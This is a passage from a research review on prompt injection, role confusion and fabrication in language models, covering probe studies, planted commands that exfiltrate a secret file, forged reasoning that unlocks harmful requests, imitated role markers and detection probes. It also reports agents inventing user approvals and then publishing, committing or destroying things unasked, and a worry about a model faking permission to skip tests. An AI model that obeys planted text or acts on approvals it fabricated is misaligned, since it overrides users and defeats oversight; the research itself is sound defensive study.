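Cross-source conflation is the factual error most like prompt injection, because in both a model treats content from one source as if it came from another. The thesis would be much stronger if models often made this error with clearly labelled sources in their context. Alvarez and colleagues can't say how often it happens, because their recorded conversations rarely combined different kinds of source. They planted 50 wrong attributions, one per answer, and the checker caught all 50. This shows that software can catch simple cases, but it doesn't measure how often models produce them.

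### A false page that gives no orders

A retrieved page can contain a false statement but no command, a case that falls between fabrication and prompt injection. Suppose an intruder changes the airline's page to give customers seven days to claim. An assistant that repeats this has not fabricated anything, because the context supports it, and has not followed an injected instruction. *HalluWorld* (2026) treats trusting misinformation as a different failure from misreading a fact, one that needs a different remedy. It also requires each test to specify which world the answer should match and what to do when sources conflict. Without that specification, the seven-day answer could be marked correct because it matches the page or incorrect because it contradicts the airline's actual rules.

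Grounding research usually scores a model on whether its answer matches the document it was given. Si and colleagues used a set of questions named FaithEval, in which each passage contradicts common knowledge and the passage's answer is scored as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage, but when given the false passages, it adopted their answers 47.5% of the time. CANOE raised that rate for Llama-3-8B from 52.0% to 74.6%. This is an improvement on the test, but it would also help someone who plants false passages.

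Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens even without false passages in training. For one set of questions, they had both a true and a false passage. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 84.5% of the time when it was true and 29.6% when it was false. After the paired training, which included no passages from this set and no deliberately false ones, it gave the false answer 47.0% of the time. The two Qwen models changed by less than four points each.

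The original model probably resisted false passages because they contradicted its memory, not because it tracked sources well, since it had no way to distinguish the true and false passages by origin. Memory offers no protection on facts the model never learned, such as one airline's refund deadline. Ahdritz and Kleiman's models could rank sources but still repeated claims from the bad ones, which suggests that knowing the source doesn't reliably help either.

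*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe, can also cause them to override a source without saying so. Llama-3.1-8B followed its source 97.1% of the time when the paper classed that source as confirming and 89.9% of the time when it was opposing. When the model reasoned first, this 7.2-point gap grew to 12.4 points.

The assistant could avoid much of the trouble by naming its source. "The fares page gives seven days" is true even if the page is wrong, and it lets the customer check. But this only works for statements, not actions. Suppose the intruder instead changes the page to give a false email address for the claims office. The page still contains no command, and the customer wants to send a claim. The assistant believes the address is correct and mails her documents to the intruder. A rule that tool output has no authority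 would not stop this, since the assistant was following the customer's wishes. To prevent it, the assistant would have to doubt the page's reliability or have a mail tool restricted to approved addresses.

This case allows a test of premise 5 that ordinary grounding scores do not provide. Training a model to rely on its context could teach it to treat documents as evidence, and it should then resist planted commands at least as well as before. The training could instead teach it to defer to whatever the context contains, and injections would then succeed more often. Neither Si and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include an injection test in their main experiments, and a brief search found no study that trained a model to trust its context and then measured its resistance to injected text.

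The nearest result comes from *TRACER* (2026), which trains in the opposite direction, teaching models to resist commands in outside text, including retrieved documents. Attacks through such documents succeeded 5.5% of the time when markers set the document apart and a system prompt explained how to treat it. Without the prompt, the rate was 10.0%, and without the markers it was 11.3%. So the labels around a document affect whether a model obeys commands inside it. The missing experiment would put the same commands into passages for Zhang and colleagues' models before and after paired training, with the labels unchanged, and count how many commands the models obeyed.

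## How models judge who is speaking

When the airline's assistant obeys the planted sentence, we can't tell from its output whether it mistook the web page for the customer. Ye and colleagues developed probes to check this by estimating which role the model internally assigns to a piece of text. Their results are the strongest evidence for premise 3 as it applies to instructions, although other experiments from 2026 suggest that role tags matter more than Ye and colleagues claim.

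### Probes that learn only from tags

In real chats, a text's style varies with its role. A model's reasoning, for example, often reads like hurried notes. To separate the effect of the role tag from that of style, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage under each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the hidden states had to come from the tag.

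Their probe extends the earlier formula to more than two labels. Each role r has its own weights w_r and constant b_r, and the probability that a token with hidden state h belongs to role r is

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

The sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. A passage's user score is the average probability for "user" over the passage, and the scores for the other roles are computed the same way.

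A probe could also have relied on position. In many chat templates the assistant's reply comes after its reasoning, so a probe could learn to label any text that starts late as a reply. Ye and colleagues added random filler to the start of the other versions to even out the starting positions. They then accepted a probe only if it worked on both new web text and real, correctly tagged chats. The second requirement is fairly demanding because the probe had never been trained on a chat.

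### Style against tags

The main demonstration uses one short chat between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, including the model's reasoning. It runs the same text through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything under user tags. The reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under user tags, where its user score was 2%. If tags determined the role, the reasoning score should have been high only with the correct tags.

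One chat can't establish much, and gpt-oss-20b is a favourable choice of model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that it separates all the roles especially well, and that fewer models have a clear linear separation for reasoning than for user and assistant text.

A larger test covered four open models. Ye and colleagues took the human messages from 200 real conversations, had each model write its own replies, and put each whole conversation under tool tags. These are the results for the human messages:

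| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the models had relied on the tags, the user score under tool tags would have been close to zero and the tool score close to 100%. Tool tags affected the models' own replies even less, and those replies still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text.

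Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate the same internal feature, and that style outweighs tags when the two conflict. The shared feature is well supported, because a probe trained only to identify tags also responded to style in untagged text. The second claim is less secure. Training did not require the probe to ignore style, because style never varied between the tags. The model could also represent the tag along another direction that training did not require the probe to find. Even by this probe's measure, tool tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points.

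Putting a whole conversation under a tool tag is also an extreme case. When Ye and colleagues hid a command in a Wikipedia page, as an attacker might, the command's user score averaged 51% over 100 attacks and its tool score averaged 33%. This is still serious confusion, but the scores are far from those in the table.

The models' behaviour suggests the same. If a model couldn't tell a planted command from a user's request, it should usually obey the command. But when Ye and colleagues tested agents with access to a secret file, ordinary planted commands succeeded 26% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and only 0% to 2% of the time with the other models. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models memorising what common attacks look like. They point out that human attackers who keep adjusting their wording succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. That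 explanation is reasonable, but the results would also fit a tag that has a real but limited effect. The user's message in that test also warned the agent about malicious commands, which may have helped it resist them.

### From misreading to obedience

To test whether models act on their mistakes about roles, Ye and colleagues added a passage to each of 313 harmful requests. The passage imitated the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests without the passage and about 60% on average with it. Absurd reasons for allowing the request worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the argument.

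Next, they had another model reword the passages to remove the target's stylistic habits but keep the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Removing one habit at a time gave intermediate results on gpt-oss-20b. Changing only the pronouns lowered the reasoning score from 79% to 75% and the success rate from 61% to 58%. Removing one characteristic phrase lowered them to 65% and 42%, and rewriting the clipped sentences as normal prose lowered them to 42% and 26%.

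These experiments are good evidence that style affects whether a model complies, but weaker evidence that role confusion is the reason, because rewording can also change other things, such as how forceful the conclusion sounds. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by reasoning score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. However, those attempts combined the original and reworded passages, so the trend partly repeats the comparison between them.

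A second experiment, on commands planted in web pages, avoids much of this problem by never changing the command. Ye and colleagues put a command to send out a secret file into 212 wrappers. Some wrappers stated who was speaking, some imitated the format of a chat, and others had no bearing on roles. They measured the user score of the command's own tokens, leaving out the wrapper. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, commands with the lowest user scores succeeded 2% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 70% of the time.

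A wrapper that names the user might work for some reason unrelated to the user score. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model that includes both:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 · U + 0.84 · (wrapper names the user) − 0.64 · (wrapper names a tool)

U is the user score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not, and the baseline is a wrapper that names the assistant. For a wrapper that names the user, raising U from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the predicted success rate from 47% to 62%, so the user score carries information beyond the role the wrapper names.

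In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a similar pattern in two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probes to measure how much planted text resembled system text, which is not quite what Ye and colleagues measured. They compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. The probes distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. Successful attacks therefore looked more like privileged text inside the models. But a measure of how far attention shifts away from the user's task identified successful attacks better, with an AUC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. Role confusion may be only part of what makes an attack work, or the adapted probes may measure it poorly.

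Premise 4 requires changing the encoding while leaving the words alone, and none of this work does that. Ye and colleagues changed the words and then measured the encoding. A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to what controls behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found this with conflicts between system and user instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97%, against 80% from the type and phrasing of the conflict alone. The researchers then pushed hidden states along several such directions to try to make the model follow the system instruction. On the four conflicts tested, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system instruction from 13% to only 16%, while the average of four separate probes' directions raised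 it to 53%.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could tell from a Qwen model's hidden states whether a command was an instruction or data, but editing that distinction strongly affected the model's choice of tool only when they did so in later layers. Ye and colleagues' middle-layer probes might therefore detect confusion at a point where correcting it would change little.

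### Position and the official tag

Ye and colleagues found that position outweighed the tag for system text. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the 100th token. Untagged text at the very start had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily after that. The real system message scored only about 5%. They had trained their probes in a way that ruled out any link between position and role, so the link must have come from the model. They tested only gpt-oss-20b, and warn that models differ a lot in how they are trained on system messages.

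Position differs from style because an attacker who controls a web page can't move the page to the start of the context. This result therefore supports premise 3's claim about weak marking, but not its claim about cues that anyone can imitate. It could still matter to the airline, because the system score also fell quickly when the system message was at the start, as it normally is. The model might not recognize rules near the end of a long system message as system text at all.

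A model may still follow an instruction that has a low system score. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. They tested 14 open models and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. In one task, instructions from five sources each require a different capitalisation of the same names, so simple code can determine which source the model followed.

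When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models favored the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the lines were in separate messages. When later lines conflicted with an opening instruction from the operator, such as the airline, Qwen 3 models favored the operator's instruction only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b.

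In the two gpt-oss models, when the operator's instruction came last, it won about 88% of the time in a real developer message, but 54% to 63% of the time in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator. So claiming a role did not give text the same authority as having its tag. The developer message also won more often at the end of the conversation than at the start, whereas the system score in Ye and colleagues' experiment fell with distance from the start. Their experiment measured system text, not developer text, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it harder to treat a role score as a measure of authority.

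The tag didn't always help the operator. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation over a competing one less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in labelled user text. This may be because chat templates put the tool definitions in that same message. The drop didn't occur in formatting tasks, which involve no tools.

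The models also favoured users over tools less than the instruction hierarchy requires. When a user's instruction conflicted with a tool's, gpt-oss-20b followed the user in 77% of the replies that followed either one, gpt-oss-120b in 69%, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning in 53%. The instructions were harmless single lines with no suspicious content for the models to go by, which arguably makes them a cleaner test of roles than attacks would be.

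Balp-Straffon and colleagues found similar variety in eight models. They compared how models handle two conflicting instructions when one is in the system message and the other in the user message, and when both are in a single user message. Moving the first instruction into the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. Special tokens also affect how much authority a model gives to text. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four open model families. In three of them, they traced much of a planted instruction's authority to the model's learned representation of the genuine marker token rather than to the text's style.

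In these studies, the role tag has considerable influence of its own in some models, but in others it has almost none or even the opposite of the intended effect. The results don't support the strongest version of Ye and colleagues' claim, that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it.

### Content and structure

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an account that fits this variety better. It divides the cues models use to judge who is speaking into content cues, which are the style and meaning of a message, and structure cues, which are the markers around it. An outsider can imitate both, because even ordinary tokens that look like a role marker may influence a model.

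To measure separately how misleading content and imitation speaker markers affect models, researchers gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so the content suggested several speakers but the real markers showed only one. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue about the speaker, and added imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about the merged messages but failed with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers.

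The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't show that any model uses a fixed mix of cues. The test also relies on the model's report, which may not match how it treats the text when it acts. But the failures are hard to dismiss, because the correct answer was always in the input.

A model could always tell who is speaking by looking back to the last real special token that opens a message and reading the role after it. This works because properly configured chat software converts typed imitations of special tokens into ordinary tokens, so real ones appear only where the software puts them.

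Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small network can do this, with two layers and one attention head in each. The first layer records, for each token, whether a marker comes just before it. The second finds the most recent role word with such a record. In a simplified form, the network's decision depends on a score

z = (1 − w) · C + w · r

The network classifies a message as coming from the user if z is positive and from a tool if z is negative. The content score C is positive when the nearby words are more typical of users than of tools. The variable r is +1 if the role word is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network relies on structure instead of content.

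To find the role word, the second layer gives each candidate a bonus that depends on

s_real + η · s_fake

Here s_real is close to 1 if the word follows a real marker, s_fake is close to 1 if it follows an imitation, and η sets how much imitations count. The following table shows how three versions of the network respond to attacks:

| Rule | Imitated content only | Imitated markers only | Both |
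|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone (w = 0) | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker (w = 1, η = 1) | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only (w = 1, η = 0) | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The entries for content hold with high probability and under certain conditions, since a short message can be untypical of its author by chance.

Training might not produce the correct rule because the data may not determine η. If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, s_fake is zero everywhere and η has no effect on any output. A network that trusts imitations then performs exactly as well as one that ignores them, so the data can't be used to distinguish the two rules. The same applies to content as long as users always sound like users and tools always sound like tools. Edelman and colleagues don't prove which rule a real model will learn.

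### What training against attacks teaches

They do show it happening in a tiny model. They generated artificial conversations in which users, tools and the assistant each tend to use different tokens, and in which the assistant should respond differently to users and tools. They trained a two-layer network in three stages:

1. **Pretraining:** 90% of the documents had no markers at all, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
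2. **Instruction tuning:** every message had real special tokens around it, and content always matched the role.
3. **Training against attacks:** in half of the documents, a user or tool message had content typical of the other role, while the correct response still depended on the real role.

After the second stage, the network was almost perfect on normal conversations and resisted imitated markers, but imitated content fooled it. It attended almost entirely to content near the end of the previous message. After the third stage, it resisted imitated content, but imitated markers now fooled it. It had shifted its attention to role words at the start of messages, whether the markers were real or imitated. An attack that combined both kinds of cue worked before and after the third stage.

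A network this small, trained on meaningless tokens, is only an illustration. Edelman and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on questions about which message a quotation came from, once with examples of imitated content and once with examples of imitated markers. They tested it on attacks that were not in the training data, and measured how often it identified the source correctly:

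| Version of the model | No attack | Imitated content | Imitations of Qwen's markers | Imitations of other markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on imitated content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Trained on imitated markers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked perfectly against new attacks of its own kind and did little or nothing against the other. Zhang and colleagues' models learned a similar shortcut when their training data let them use the type of question to decide whether to answer. A developer who saw only this table's results for attacks that matched the training might reasonably conclude that the model had learned to track roles.

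The result is also a problem for premise 5. Training on one kind of imitation didn't carry over to another, even though the task, the question and the two possible answers were the same. A benefit that carries over from instructions to facts would have to generalize much further. Training on both kinds of imitation at once might produce something more general, but Edelman and colleagues don't report that combination.

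### Impersonating the user to commercial models

Edelman and colleagues also tested commercial models as agents, with planted text that imitated both the content and the markers of a user's turn. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for testing attacks on agents. Some of its malicious tasks are so plainly harmful that a model may refuse them no matter who asks. They therefore also had the real user request the same tasks, and compared how often the model complied with the user and with the planted text.

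Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 29.7% when it came from planted text, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% for the user and 47.8% for the planted text. The planted text was less effective than the user's request on Claude Opus 4.8 (34.8% for the user, 22.0% for the planted text) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.5% and 43.2%). In a simpler set of tasks, where the attacker wanted the same kinds of things as ordinary users, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

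This comparison helps show why a model obeyed a planted command. A model that recognised the command as part of a tool's output but was careless about authority would probably still hesitate somewhat more than it would over a user's request. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 showed hardly any extra hesitation, as one would expect if they mistook the planted text for the user's. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the companies can run probes on these models.

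The test conditions favoured the attacker because Edelman and colleagues let the planted text reach the model without the punctuation changes that AgentDojo's standard software makes. With the standard software, GPT-5.4 still obeyed the planted text 87% as often as the user, but the attack on Claude Opus 5 failed. With another data format, which also altered the attacker's punctuation, the figures were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5. The companies that make these models have all since released newer ones.

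Ye and colleagues report that the latest closed models mostly withstand imitations of their reasoning, seemingly because they have learned to treat their own reasoning as suspect when it isn't in their usual style. If so, the models would still be judging by style, only more strictly, rather than tracking sources better. Outsiders would need access to the models' hidden states to confirm this.

### Catching the mistake from outside the model

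The model may be wrong about a message's role, but the software that assembled the context always has a record of it. Edelman and colleagues used this to detect attacks. If the software recorded that a passage came from a tool but the model represents it as something else, the software can raise an alarm before the model acts.

They first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B gave wrong answers for exactly the passages that had fooled them. But when the attacker added an instruction to give a false answer about the source, the method caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma and only 25% of those on Qwen. An attacker can therefore easily manipulate what a model reports about a source separately from how the model represents that source.

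Probes were harder to fool. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on artificial conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, so the probes could not learn from style. These conversations had many turns, with roles that changed from one message to the next, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single messages of web text. The new probes caught every attack that contained the instruction to give a false answer. In a broader test, they caught more than 99% of attacks with no false alarms. They did better than probes trained directly on examples of attacks, and better than probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, even after Edelman and colleagues had tried more than 100 settings for that method and kept the best.

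This supports the central idea of role confusion with better probes, since the model internally represents tool text as something else when an attack of this kind works. But the broader test included only attacks that had succeeded at least once in eight attempts, so it can't show whether the probes detect no such change when an attack fails. That would be stronger evidence for premise 4. Gupta and Tembey's experiment did include failed attacks. An adapted version of the older probes gave these lower scores on average than successful attacks, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot.

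The probes also detect only impersonation. The airline could use one to stop a planted sentence that the model mistakes for the customer's, but the probe would miss a sentence that the model correctly attributes to the web page and still obeys.

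## When a model mistakes its own words for someone else's

An agent can also obey an instruction that it wrote itself. Suppose the airline's assistant asks the customer whether it should send her claim form. Before she answers, it writes "Yes, please send it", takes this for her reply and sends the form. The reply is fabricated, and it works like a prompt injection because the model treats it as the customer's instruction. If fabrication and prompt injection do share a cause, this kind of error is a good place to look for it.

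### Approvals that nobody gave

Programmers have reported such cases with Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which a Claude model runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two from January. In the first, Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked why, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, the agent had not finished a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question in Dwyer's voice, saying that this was enough and that Dwyer would check the Paris route by hand.

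Dwyer returned to the subject in April with cases from other people, in *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026). In one, Claude told itself to tear down a user's H100, an expensive AI chip, and then insisted that the user had given the order. On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, left alone to monitor training runs, sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and then did what the message said. Someone replied with a case from March, in which Claude had asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). After a notice that a background task had finished, Claude wrote, "Yes, please commit." This time, when the user objected, Claude agreed that the user hadn't written the message and said it would disregard it.

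These are anecdotes, and Dwyer points out that people tend to notice only when the agent gives itself permission for something bad. So we can't infer from them how often this happens, or whether models mostly invent approval for what they were about to do anyway. One reply to Young raises the latter worry. A model inclined to skip a failing test could invent a user who allows it, and would then be both cheating and following instructions.

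Dwyer calls the bug "categorically distinct" from hallucination and from giving an agent too much access. The point about access is fair. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but Dwyer wanted the agent to be able to publish articles and just hadn't asked it to do so.

 

Separating this error from hallucination is harder to defend. "That was your message" is a fabrication because it states an unsupported claim as fact. The one difference from the 90-day deadline is that the model could have identified the message's author by reading the tag, provided the tag was right, whereas it had no information about the deadline.

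### The model or the software

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the context and carries out the model's commands. On this theory, the harness labels the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. This matters for the thesis because a model that relies on a false label has tracked its sources as well as it could.

| What may have happened | Tag on the invented message | Where the fault lies |
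|---|---|---|
| The harness stored the model's text as a user message | User | The harness |
| The model wrote a user's line within its own turn and later misjudged it | Assistant | The model |
| The model wrote a marker that opens a user's turn, and the harness let it stand | User | Both |

The wording counts against Dwyer's theory, since "Please deploy" sounds like a user, not a model's reasoning. Dwyer later added that people had seen similar behaviour elsewhere, including on ChatGPT's website. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report by a user of another coding tool, Cursor, describes invented user messages appearing in a conversation with Claude Opus 4.7, including one that chose option B in Chinese. A fault in Claude Code alone would not explain these reports.

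Still, a software bug can make a model look confused. In a report on a different problem, Anthropic traced complaints of forgetfulness and odd tool choices to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews.

Anthropic appears not to have published an explanation of the invented messages. The closest it comes is in the release notes for a July 2026 update to Claude Code, where it writes that notices about background tasks now make clear that nobody has typed anything, so that the agent doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fits the March case, where such a notice came just before the invented approval. The notice may have arrived when a user's reply would normally come next, and the model wrote one itself. The word "fabricated" suggests that Anthropic thinks the model is at least partly at fault, and its fix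 is to state more clearly where the notices come from. Anthropic gives no figures on how well this works.

Screenshots can't settle the dispute because they leave out the role tags. The exact token sequence from one of these sessions would.

### Whose word was it?

Dwyer also mentions that the mix-ups seem to happen when a conversation nears the context limit. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard ran a related test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In each trial, a model either received two words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to label the second word as supplied or its own. The six open models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

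When asked immediately, all six models recognised their own words 100% of the time, but a model that always answered "mine" would score the same. The smallest Gemma was right about only 47.9% of the supplied words in one version of the test, claiming about half of them as its own. Llama 3.3 was right about at least 94.4% of them.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They now correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Their typical mistake was to attribute their own words to the user, as in Dwyer's cases.

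Those percentages mix the ability to tell the words apart with a leaning towards one answer. A standard measure separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of a model's own words that it labels as its own, and F is the share of supplied words that it mislabels as its own. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, even if it gives one answer more often than the other. The averages above give an H of 0.38 and an F of 0.24, so d′ is about 0.4.

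Even this low figure depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.3, which scored 2.01 with the shorter list and 1.62 with the longer one. Most of the others scored close to 0. One Gemma model got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. So most of these models could hardly tell their own words from the supplied ones, and answered "supplied" by default.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both kinds of word to about 57% on average. With the shorter list, the smallest Gemma's d′ fell to −0.95. Guessing would give a d′ near zero, so the model must have had some information about the source and attached the wrong label to it. Llama 3.3's d′ improved to 2.28, but its higher confidence ratings now tended to go with wrong answers.

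The failures are harder to interpret because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default of Ollama, the program that ran the models. That default has often been only a few thousand tokens. If the longer conversations exceeded it, some models may no longer have had the words in their input. Llama 3.3 scored well, though, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are small compared with today's best, so the results are weak evidence about the Claude models in Dwyer's reports.

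### Words put in a model's mouth

A model can also make the opposite judgement and treat words marked with its own tag as someone else's. Some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the assistant's reply, called a prefill. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefills to study how Anthropic's models check whether they meant to say something.

Lindsey gave models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Instead of letting them answer, he filled in a random word, such as "bread", as their reply. He then asked whether they had meant to say it or it was an accident. They typically called it an accident. A model that relied on the tag alone would have accepted the word, because the tag marked it as the assistant's.

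The next step was to change the model's activations from before the prefill. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He added a multiple of v to the hidden states at the tokens of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had meant to write "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

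Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey also added the direction for an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general. Adding the right direction after the prefill did not have a similar effect, so the model's acceptance depended on what its activations contained before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed some of it.

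Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier "intentions", meaning its stored predictions of what it was going to say. A more modest reading is that the added direction made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible answer when the model reconsidered it. Either way, the model judges authorship partly by how well the words fit what it would have said. An outsider who can't change the activations might therefore pass this check by writing something the model was likely to say. A similar weakness may have helped the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues planted.

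Such a check also works only if the earlier activations are still available. In another post, Young notes that many reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. A model asked afterwards whether it meant to write something may no longer have the reasoning that led to it.

Lindsey's success rate of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a concept that someone had added to its activations. Later work has challenged such tests. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B seemed to detect added concepts with up to 97.3% accuracy on a yes/no test. But the additions pushed it equally towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and its apparent success came entirely from this general push.

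The objection doesn't fully carry over. Lindsey had run the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. Hahami and colleagues also found that Llama could pick out which of ten sentences had received the addition up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, which a push towards "yes" can't explain. They did not repeat the prefill experiment. Lindsey names that experiment's main weaknesses, which are the small number of prompts and a situation that never arises in normal use.

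### A mark on the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for an internal mark that sets a model's own messages apart. They presented each of 150 short, neutral descriptions as an assistant, user or system message to 25 open models from 14 developers. The models hadn't written any of the texts, so the experiment tests whether they register the role the conversation assigns to each text.

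For each layer they compared the distances between the three versions:

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

D is the distance between the hidden states for the same text in two roles. A low R means that the two outside versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. In Qwen3.8-27B, R was 0.26 after the first layer. A layer counted as carrying the mark if the assistant version was the odd one out in at least 80% of the held-out texts. A model counted as having the mark if it had such a layer beyond the first third of its depth.

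They also asked each model who had written the message.

| | Recognised its own messages | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had the mark | 7 models | 6 models |
| Had no mark | 0 models | 12 models |

If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability of all seven falling in the top row would be only 0.004. To count as recognizing its own messages, a model only had to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for them than for other messages. Eighteen models failed to do this, although the tag was in their input.

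Li and colleagues then edited the mark. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced one version's values along those directions with the other's. They did this in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Giving an assistant message the user's values cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Editing random directions had much less effect. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

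A guessing game tested whether models use the mark when nobody asks about authorship. In one message, the writer says they have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message and make a guess if the user wrote it. Four of the six models played well enough for the test. The edits either moved these models towards the other role or had no clear effect.

This experiment is the kind needed to support premise 4, because the words stay the same and only the encoding changes. It shows that some models use an internal mark of origin to decide what to do, at least when distinguishing their own messages from a user's.

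However, the mark may depend on a fragile cue. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. Without that block, and with reasoning turned off, the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The two gpt-oss models depended much less on such formatting. Training seems to matter more than design, since Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training models as agents produces the mark.

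### One mark for claims and actions

Premise 5 requires a single weakness to cause both false claims and wrongful obedience. The editing experiment is the closest evidence for this so far. The same few directions affected both a factual claim (who the model said wrote a message) and an action (which role it took in a game). A model that lacked the mark could plausibly go wrong in both ways at once, as Claude seemed to when it published Dwyer's draft and then said that Dwyer had told it to.

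But this mark could not have prevented the invented deadline. A model writes its whole reply, so the deadline would carry the same mark whether the model read it on the page, remembered it or guessed it.

Its relevance to ordinary prompt injection is also limited. The edits make a model mistake a user's message for its own, or the reverse. Li and colleagues say this is the kind of confusion that injection exploits. But the sentence planted in the airline's page works if the model mistakes a tool's output for the customer's words, and the experiment didn't include tool messages. The models without the mark didn't distinguish their own messages from outside ones, but a model with the mark could still confuse one outside source with another.

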